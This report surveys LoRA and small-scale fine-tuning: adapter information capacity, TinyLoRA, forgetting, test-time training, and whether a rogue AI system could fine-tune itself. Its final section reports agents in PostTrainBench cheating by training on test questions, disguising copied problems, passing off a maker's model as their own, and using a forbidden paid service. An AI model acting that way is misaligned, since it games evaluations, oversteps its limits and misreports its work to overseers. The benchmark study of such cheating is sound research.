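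Experiments have given conflicting results. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov, 2026) compared fine-tuning methods on eight-billion-weight models using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same problem. LoRA did about equally well at all low ranks, then failed abruptly as the rank rose. Two related methods, DoRA and QuanTA, stayed stable over a wider range of settings and were competitive with full fine-tuning while updating less than 0.6 per cent of the parameters. Higher ranks have more parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain LoRA's failure. The changes made by the failed adapters were concentrated in a few directions, which suggests a problem with the training process. Low ranks therefore look like the safer choice for reinforcement learning, and they also need the least compute.

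### Counting the bits

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to suffice, based on a comparison of how many bits of information training can supply with how many an adapter can store. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The company used a policy gradient method, the family to which GRPO also belongs. The model makes an attempt, receives a score at the end, and updates its parameters by

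G = S × Adv

S is the direction that would make the same attempt more likely next time. Adv, the advantage, is the attempt's score minus the average score for that problem. The update makes such a solution more likely if Adv is positive and less likely if it is negative. S can be computed from the model and the text it wrote, without knowing whether the answer was right, so all the update's information about the task comes from Adv. A quantity with B possible values carries at most log₂B bits, so a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

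The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could supply at most

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than nine for every bit of information. Thinking Machines did the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts provide at most 5.3 million bits, and the company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

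Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information, because the model can learn from every token of the desired output. A language model's prediction error on typical training text is about one bit per token, so memorising a billion tokens takes about a billion bits. The table compares several runs with the capacity of adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes that each parameter stores 2 bits, a figure Thinking Machines took from earlier research on whole models. Under that assumption, each unit of rank adds about 5.5 million bits.

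| Training run | Most information it can supply | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 320,000 attempts | 320,000 bits | 1, about 6 per cent full |
| Reinforcement learning, 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million bits | 1, nearly full |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 73 million bits | About 14 |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 103 million bits | About 19 |
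| Text, 1 billion tokens | 1 billion bits | About 180 |
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 20 billion bits | None: the whole model could store only 16 billion |

These calculations fit the results on raw text. Biderman and colleagues' largest adapter had roughly 640 million parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits, and 20 billion tokens of Python would contain about fifteen times that much information. The calculations fit the question-and-answer results less well, because the rank-64 adapter had room for more than four times the information in the programming set, yet scored eight points below full fine-tuning. A bit count can show that an adapter is too small, but an adapter that is large enough may still learn poorly.

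The argument depends on several assumptions. The limit of one bit per attempt applies to policy gradient methods that score each attempt only as pass or fail. A graded score or feedback on every token can supply more, while a problem on which every attempt fails supplies no information. Memorising text takes one bit per token, but a model can learn a general rule from many examples without storing them all. Models learn this way in pretraining, from far more text than they could memorise.

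The argument also requires that an adapter not fill up with noise, since much of the text in an attempt of several thousand tokens has nothing to do with its score. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why this need not happen. Features of the text that lead to correct answers repeatedly coincide with above-average scores, so their effects add up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning has no scores to separate useful features from accidental ones, so the model learns to imitate both.

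The capacity figure came from whole models, and adapters might have stored less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) tested this by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so it carried exactly 11 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. Predictions could therefore improve only through memorisation. LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on MLP layers stored about 50 per cent more than attention-layer adapters of the same size, in line with Thinking Machines' results. The longest runs used a model of only 2.2 million weights. In shorter runs on larger models, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter on two Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but only 0.7 to 1.3 on three smaller Pythia models.

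These capacities took very long training to reach, and ordinary fine-tuning can fall far short of them. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for two eight-billion-weight models to recall an invented phone book. Recall improved with rank and worsened as the book grew, and a 64,000-token book was too much for a single large adapter. A token carries at most about 17 bits in these models, so that book held at most about a million bits, roughly a fifth of what even a rank-1 adapter on every layer could store in theory. An operator who wants a model to recall exact facts should therefore expect much less than 2 bits per parameter.

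Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its examples. They also planted secret numbers in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so never earned a reward for one. More parameters would not have helped, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that a model already produces occasionally, whether it uses LoRA or full fine-tuning.

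### Training with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues tested how far the number of parameters can fall. Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA trains millions of parameters in a model of this size, so they designed a smaller method, TinyLoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA takes the strongest components of each weight matrix (the top two in the main experiments) and learns only how to remix them:

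W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the chosen components, and P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices. All of these stay fixed during training, which changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an accuracy of 76 per cent on GSM8K before it was trained on that benchmark. Training 13 parameters raised its accuracy to 91 per cent with reinforcement learning and 83 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent with reinforcement learning and 84 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

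Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. No useful body of mathematics fits into that space, so the model must already have known nearly everything it needed to solve the problems, and training almost entirely elicited that knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that training changed mainly the style of the model's answers, for example by making them longer, which often helps with maths. Their other results also support this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 per cent of their best performance, as expected if they have more ability to elicit. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

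The size of the gain is uncertain. In a second comparison, Morris and colleagues used other researchers' baseline for the same untrained model, which was 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score to 91.8, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The large gap between the two baselines suggests that the prompt or the method of reading off answers accounts for much of the 15-point gain. Harder tests provide better evidence. Across six sets of maths problems, the average score rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters captured about two-thirds of the improvement.

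All of these tests were in maths. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries, using a model with four billion weights. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning. They then used it as a teacher for a TinyLoRA adapter, scoring every token the student wrote instead of only its final answer. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy, though the model already had part of that accuracy before this training. In maths, the students earned about 10 per cent more reward than TinyLoRA adapters trained directly with reinforcement learning. A very small adapter can therefore hold more than it easily learns through reinforcement learning alone.

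Zhu and colleagues also proved that such gains are more than memorised answers. If C bits are enough to describe the trained change, and the model does well on m training problems, then its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is unlikely to be lower by much more than

√(C × ln 2 / 2m).

This margin is small when the description is short and the training set is large. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's, depending on the subject. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training set, so it is evidence only of specialisation.

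### What LoRA changes inside the model

Two models can score equally well after training even if training changed them in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) examined these changes with the same decomposition that TinyLoRA uses. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to a matrix's existing components. LoRA added strong new components unlike any in the original, which the researchers called intruder dimensions. A component counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original component is below a chosen threshold. The researchers found intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, but none in a maths model at rank 2,048, where LoRA behaves much more like full fine-tuning.

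Intruder dimensions make a model forget. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of one maths model to 30 per cent of its size, the model forgot a third less and its test accuracy fell by only 0.1 per cent. The new skill evidently did not depend on the intruders being that strong.

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after a single run. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of Python, the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7 per cent on tests of common sense and general science, against 54.5 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the reverse when they taught one model six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, with the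 lowest ranks losing most. The test used RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. A system that tried to improve itself through a long series of adapter runs would still have to guard against this forgetting.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths or medicine, using supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They then measured gains in the subject and losses in general ability, which covered following instructions, factual knowledge and reasoning.

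| Training | Method | Maths | General ability after maths | Medicine | General ability after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Supervised | Full fine-tuning | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| | LoRA, rank 32 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | Full fine-tuning | 47.6 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 46.9 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 |

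Supervised fine-tuning with a rank-8 adapter improved maths scores less than half as much as full fine-tuning did. Capacity may explain part of the gap. The adapter had about 20 million parameters, which can store about 40 million bits, and the training set contained 50,000 worked solutions. The solutions would exceed that capacity if they averaged more than about 800 tokens, and written-out reasoning is often longer than that. Capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates a model's existing components instead of adding new ones, reached 46.9 per cent in maths with slightly fewer parameters and lost only 2.6 points of general ability. Supervised LoRA did worse still on Llama 3.2, which has three billion weights. It left the model weaker at maths than before, while full fine-tuning raised the model's score from about 28 to 34 per cent.

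With GRPO, the two methods were within a point of each other on Qwen2.5, and general ability rose slightly after maths training. Longer training made the LoRA model more reliable on problems within its reach but reduced the number it could solve at all. Between steps 200 and 500, its chance of solving a maths problem at the first attempt rose from 46.9 to 49.2 per cent, but its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts fell from 76.7 to 73.8 per cent. Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern, with a larger fall in the 64-attempt figure.

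### What fits in an adapter

In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scores, improvement is limited by how often the starting model succeeds and how many attempts the operator can generate, rather than by the number of trained parameters. A rank-1 adapter can hold the information from several million attempts, and far smaller adapters can capture much of the improvement in maths. Such adapters can make a model use a skill consistently, reason at greater length or adopt a required format.

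New material, by contrast, uses up the adapter's capacity. An adapter 0.5% the size of a dense 70-billion-parameter model has 350 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could store about 700 million tokens' worth of information. The B300 server described earlier would process that much text in about eight hours. In supervised fine-tuning, a small site can therefore fill an adapter of this size long before electricity becomes a serious constraint. Raising the rank tenfold would increase the capacity to 7 billion tokens and require 56 gigabytes of memory for the adapter's parameters, gradients and optimiser, which the same server has to spare. A specialised field, a programming language or a large set of documents could fit within that capacity, though recall of exact facts would be unreliable.

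A single adapter is a poor substitute for pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens, and LoRA learns more slowly from each token. An operator can get around the capacity limit in some ways. If one server has enough memory to fine-tune the full model, the operator doesn't need LoRA. For larger models, the operator can merge one adapter into the weights and then train another. Two merged rank-16 adapters can produce a change of rank 32, and a long enough series could in principle change the weights as freely as full fine-tuning, but it risks the forgetting that Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

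Keeping the adapters separate avoids that interference, but then the right one has to be chosen for each task. When Back and colleagues gave each part of a phone book its own small adapter and always picked the correct one, recall stayed high where a single adapter of the same total size had failed. In a second test, on questions about 15 research papers, they chose adapters by comparing the text of each question with the papers. Wrong choices reduced accuracy so much that the collection could do worse than one adapter trained on all the papers.

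## What abilities have small fine-tuning runs added to models?

Fine-tuning runs on two to four accelerators have produced large gains, but usually in a single subject. Much of the gain is in how reliably a model uses abilities it already had. People chose the data and the training method in all the runs below.

### Three runs on a few accelerators

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA and reinforcement learning to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights. In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026) tried to get Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to do that reasoning in Turkish. They trained a rank-64 adapter on about 16,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2.2 billion tokens of mostly energy-related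 text, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning.

| Run | Hardware and cost | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, LoRA | Two L40S cards, about 8 GPU-hours, $9 including evaluation | Average of six maths and science tests | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| | | AIME 2024, competition maths | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| TÜDÜM | Four H200s for the supervised stage | Average of six varied tests | 81.7% | 75.8% after supervised stage, 78.1% after reinforcement learning |
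| | | AIME 2024 | 82.2% | 78.9%, then 86.7% |
| EnergyGPT, LoRA | Four A100s | Multiple-choice questions on energy | 73% | 89% |
| | | Factual quality of longer answers, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| EnergyGPT, full fine-tuning | Four A100s, about 576 GPU-hours | Multiple-choice questions on energy | 73% | 86% |
| | | Factual quality of longer answers, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.76 |

The accelerators listed for each run together draw less than three kilowatts. Wang and colleagues paid about $1 per GPU-hour, so their $8 of training bought roughly four hours on both cards. An upper estimate for the TÜDÜM run is about two days on four H200s, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of peak and every example filled its 32,768-token limit in all five passes through the data.

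Tina's best-known result, on AIME 2024, is also its noisiest. The test has 30 problems, so the model went from solving 7 to solving 13. When Wang and colleagues trained otherwise similar adapters, the one at rank 32 scored 46.7 per cent on this test and the one at rank 64 scored 20.0 per cent, although their averages over all six tests differed by only 1.5 points. They also reported the best-scoring version from each run, which inflates the scores. The overall gain is better supported, because five models trained on different problem sets all averaged between 48.2 and 50.6 per cent. But DeepSeek had already trained the starting model, beyond ordinary pretraining, to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times larger.

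EnergyGPT found that a small LoRA adapter did at least as well as full fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the right answer, but fell short on the factual quality of longer answers. On those answers, which two human experts graded, full fine-tuning raised factual quality by 0.93 points out of 10, while LoRA's gain of 0.23 was too small to distinguish from chance. Both methods made the answers clearer. The adapter had only 10.5 million parameters, all in the attention layers. At 2 bits each, they could store about 21 million bits, roughly a hundredth of the information in the training text. A larger adapter that included the MLP layers might have closed part of the gap. Some of the multiple-choice gain may come from following the answer format, since the tuned models often returned just the letter, as the prompt required.

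TÜDÜM's supervised stage changed the model's behaviour as intended. The original model tended to switch to English on hard problems, and the tuned model mostly did not. On AIME 2024, the average answer shrank from 7,163 words to 4,202, and the share of answers that reached the length limit while the model was still reasoning fell from 15.6 per cent to 2.2 per cent. But the model became less accurate on all six tests, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss.

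### Training on the problem in front of the model

Test-time training adapts a model to the problem it has to solve. The idea is much older than language models. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should "get the answer that you really need, but not a more general one". With LoRA, the operator can train an adapter for one problem, keep the solution and discard the adapter.

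Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied this to open research problems with a method called TTT-Discover. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a rank-32 adapter. The method needs a problem for which a program can give every proposed solution a numerical score, such as the running time of a piece of code. Training starts with a store of simple or random solutions and repeats the following cycle 50 times:

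1. The software picks eight starting points from the store. It favours solutions with high scores, but also ones that it has rarely built on.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each, or 512 in all.
3. The program scores the attempts and adds them to the store.
4. The adapter's parameters change to make the best attempts more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which suits a model that has to perform well every time. A researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt with score R the weight

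w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point)

and, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model, uses w − 1 as the advantage. The exponential makes a small lead at the top count for much more than it would in an average. A larger β concentrates the training on the very best attempts, and the software adjusts β for each starting point because too high a value makes training unstable.

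The table compares the results with earlier records and with 25,600 separate attempts by the untrained model, as many as TTT-Discover used. The first three rows are bounds on mathematical constants, and the other two are running times of GPU programs in microseconds.

| Problem | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
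| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 | Lower | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA program on an AMD MI300X | Lower | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |

TTT-Discover set records on three of these five problems. It missed the record on the second inequality and did not beat the best human program for MLA. On other tasks, it beat the best human score in a past programming contest, by 567,062 points to 566,997, and improved a method for cleaning up single-cell biology data. The mathematical gains are numerically tiny. The new bound for Erdős's problem is about 0.013 per cent lower than the old one, and the untrained model had already beaten the old bound when given enough attempts.

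Each run cost about $500 on Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines rents out, so it ran on that company's hardware. The job is small enough for one server. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights and uses about 5.1 billion of them per token. In 16-bit form, the weights take up 234 gigabytes. At an average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 output tokens each, 25,600 attempts come to 486 million tokens. Generating and training on them takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A server with eight H100s would finish in about ten hours even at 5 per cent of its peak rate, using around 100 kilowatt-hours.

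Scoring the attempts could take longer than training on them. The mathematical solutions are programs that may run for up to ten minutes each, so running 25,600 of them could take more than 4,200 hours, or nearly two days on a machine that runs 100 at once. Timing each GPU program requires an accelerator, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues rented those from another company. Both jobs still fit the small power budget, but they depend on a fast, automatic score, which few problems outside mathematics and software have.

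### New ability or elicitation?

Researchers try to separate new ability from elicitation with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The test compares the tuned model's first answers with the best of many answers from the base model, the one that training started from. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 1 per cent chance of solving it on the first attempt (pass@1) and a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If the base model can solve the same problems given enough attempts, the improvement looks like elicitation. Problems that the tuned model solves and the base model never does are evidence of new ability.

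Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its tuned version at 128 attempts. The base models could solve almost all the problems that the tuned models could.

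A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest primary-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern held in programming, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the tuned model's solutions.

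Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, has by contrast added new ability. A model with seven billion weights that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The new ability came from the stronger model, so distillation requires either such a model or a collection of its outputs.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result. NVIDIA tried this in its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one of the resulting models, which began from the same 1.5-billion-weight model as Tina. It gained 25.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 22.0 per cent on an instruction-following test. It also became accurate on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles that the starting model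 had often failed, partly because it formatted its answers badly. Longer training therefore extended the gains to more subjects, but these are all first-attempt scores, so they can't show whether the abilities were new.

In a stronger reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) challenges the test itself, arguing that a falling pass@256 can hide newly acquired abilities. In a typical run the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is probably around 1/8 and pass@256 is almost 1, so more training on that problem can barely raise it. That training does make the model repeat its most common solutions and lose rarer ones that other problems may need.

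Chen and colleagues followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Part of this change is due to chance, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row about 60 per cent of the time. They also trained only on problems where the model failed all eight attempts, penalising the failures, and on difficult tests pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, which is three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests the gain was at most 0.4 points. The method prevents most of the losses, but the evidence that it adds much new ability is weak.

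Studies of models' internal workings also disagree about whether training adds abilities or elicits existing ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. First-attempt accuracy on primary-school maths rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Throughout, simple classifiers reading the model's internal signals detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well, so training had not improved the model's internal representation of errors. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the knowledge was there from the start. Yet pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, which elicitation alone does not obviously explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, that were undetectable early in training and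 clearly present at the end. They may have been new or, at first, too weak to measure.

A small experiment explains much of the disagreement. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models then had to chain two to four operations, and were rewarded only if every step was right. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

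| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | First-attempt success before | First-attempt success after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 examples of chains | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 examples of chains | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model knew both operations perfectly but never produced a complete chain, so it never earned a reward. After a hundred examples, it succeeded often enough to learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts from 18.0 to 48.2 per cent, which means that training did more than make existing successes reliable. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most of the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly improved its first attempts. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, learned to chain the operations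 without any examples because it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. Whether reinforcement learning adds ability therefore depends on what the starting model can occasionally do, although Qu tested this only on small models and an artificial task.

TTT-Discover fits this account. In 25,600 attempts at the TriMul problem, the untrained model found nothing close to what the trained model found. That comparison overstates the effect of training, because TTT-Discover also built on its earlier solutions, while the untrained model started from scratch each time. OpenEvolve, a search program that feeds earlier solutions back to an untrained model, reached 1.50719 on the first inequality, about 40 per cent of the way from the untrained model's result to TTT-Discover's. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts were cut short, so this comparison may also overstate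 the effect of training.

Runs as short as Tina's seem mostly to elicit abilities the model already had. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly teaches a model the format of good reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely unchanged. Their models performed best just before the measures of format became unstable, and got worse with further training. Chen and colleagues found that the base model scored higher when a correct answer counted anywhere in the response, not only in the expected place, so some of the usual gain from short runs comes from better presentation.

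Elicitation can still make a system much more capable in practice. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 80 per cent of the time, it completes about 1 per cent of jobs. At 95 per cent per step, it completes 36 per cent. Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for reliability when nobody can check which attempt was right, or when a failed attempt has consequences.

### Why gains may not add up

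TÜDÜM shows that small runs can weaken existing abilities or add little, so an operator can't count on building a much stronger model by combining many of them. The model's instruction-following score fell from 88.6 to 72.9 per cent after the supervised stage. The training examples for that stage included some system prompts, but 60 per cent of the examples were maths. Reinforcement learning on maths alone brought the instruction-following score back to only 74.9. It raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.8 points but lowered the graduate-level science score by 3.8. The resulting AIME score, from the best of six checkpoints, was 4.5 points above the original model's, or little more than one problem out of 30.

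The usual precaution against forgetting is to mix general material into the training data. Chebbi and Kolade made 1.4 per cent of their mix general text, but they tested the model only on questions about energy, so it is unclear whether this worked. An operator can also correct forgetting later if they have suitable tests and training problems for every ability worth keeping. Bingöl and Türkoğlu draw this conclusion for their own model and propose adding checkable tasks in science, programming and instruction-following.

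Suitable training data is harder to obtain than computing time. Bingöl and Türkoğlu had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, write the maths solutions for their supervised stage. They kept 9,566 of the 12,368 solutions after checking the language and the answers. For reinforcement learning, they had a smaller model try each of about 4,500 problems 12 times. They discarded the 1,652 it always failed and the 531 it always solved, since neither kind would teach much, which left 2,339. As a model improves, more problems become too easy to teach it anything, so the operator has to find harder ones whose answers a program can still check.

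Repeating the same kind of training quickly yields diminishing returns. When Chen and colleagues extended a run from 5 passes through the data to 20, average first-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. That drop could also make later runs less effective, because the model would have fewer rare successes to reinforce. Stopping early avoids much of the damage and sacrifices little first-attempt accuracy.

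Successive training stages can build on each other when one supplies what the next needs. In Qu's experiment, training on separate operations, training on examples of chains, and reinforcement learning each contributed to the final result, and none would have been enough alone. TTT-Discover's typical solution also kept improving throughout its 50 updates. In both cases, all the training served a single task with a fixed scoring method.

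Evidence on stacking adapters for different tasks is much weaker. Shuttleworth and colleagues found forgetting after merging six adapters, but that experiment used a small text classifier. None of the experiments here trained a long enough series of adapters to show whether a large model would become more able in general, or whether rehearsing old material between runs would prevent forgetting.

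## Can an AI system carry out such fine-tuning by itself?

A rogue system would have no engineers to find its training data, write its code or notice that a run had gone wrong. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This lets the model work for hours without human help. Agents have trained models to do well on single tests, but those models were far smaller than the agents.

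### Ten hours on one accelerator

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a pretrained model, a test to improve it on, one H100 and ten hours. The four models had 1.7 to 4 billion weights and no post-training. The seven tests covered competition maths (AIME 2025), primary-school maths (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), graduate-level science (GPQA), medical advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Every agent attempted all 28 combinations of model and test. Agents could search the web and run the test as often as they liked, but they received no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test's questions, changing the scoring code and submitting a different model.

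In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at programming. Before training, Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems the agent tried. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a LoRA training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, 38 per cent complete. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and the model scored 28.7 per cent on the test. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent with 40 minutes left. The calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62, and ten hours on a rented H100 cost up to $30.

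To compare agents, Rank and colleagues average each test's scores over the four models and then combine the seven averages, giving each test the weight

weight = 1 / (score of the tuned versions − score of the untrained models),

scaled so that the weights add up to one. The tuned versions are the ones that the models' makers post-trained and released. The formula gives more weight to tests on which the makers' post-training gained less, so AIME has a weight of 0.227 and function calling 0.075. Raising a test from the untrained level to the tuned level therefore adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points, whichever test it is.

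The best agent in the first version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for the versions tuned by their makers. But the untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples, because many of their failures came from answering in the wrong format.

The scores on individual tests also suggest that Opus 4.6 taught its models little and mostly drew out abilities they already had. The average score on function calling rose from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent, which accounted for more than a third of the total gain. Another quarter came from GPQA, where the score rose from 8.5 to 25.5 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. Scores on competition maths rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent overall fairly easily, just by teaching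 models to follow instructions and format their answers.

Agents beat the makers' versions in three cases. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, against 67 for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91 per cent, against 84 for Hugging Face's version. An agent also got Gemma-3-4B to 33 per cent on GPQA, against 31 for Google's version, but a two-point difference on 448 questions could easily be chance. Each agent had to raise only one score, while the makers spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training to build an assistant for many uses.

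Parameter-efficient methods were common in these runs but not essential. By the rule of thumb, full fine-tuning of a model with four billion weights takes about 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, used QLoRA in more than half of its training scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning in about two-thirds of cases. All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The agents mostly revised their data and settings, and rarely tried a different kind of training.

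### Cheating

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues had another AI system inspect each run's code, and they replaced the score of any flagged run with the untrained model's score. In one round of checks, the inspecting system found 23 cases of training on test material, by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6, the most successful agent, was flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one run it copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the version tuned by the model's maker as its own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged.

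In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to write training data. At about hour seven, after a series of failed runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

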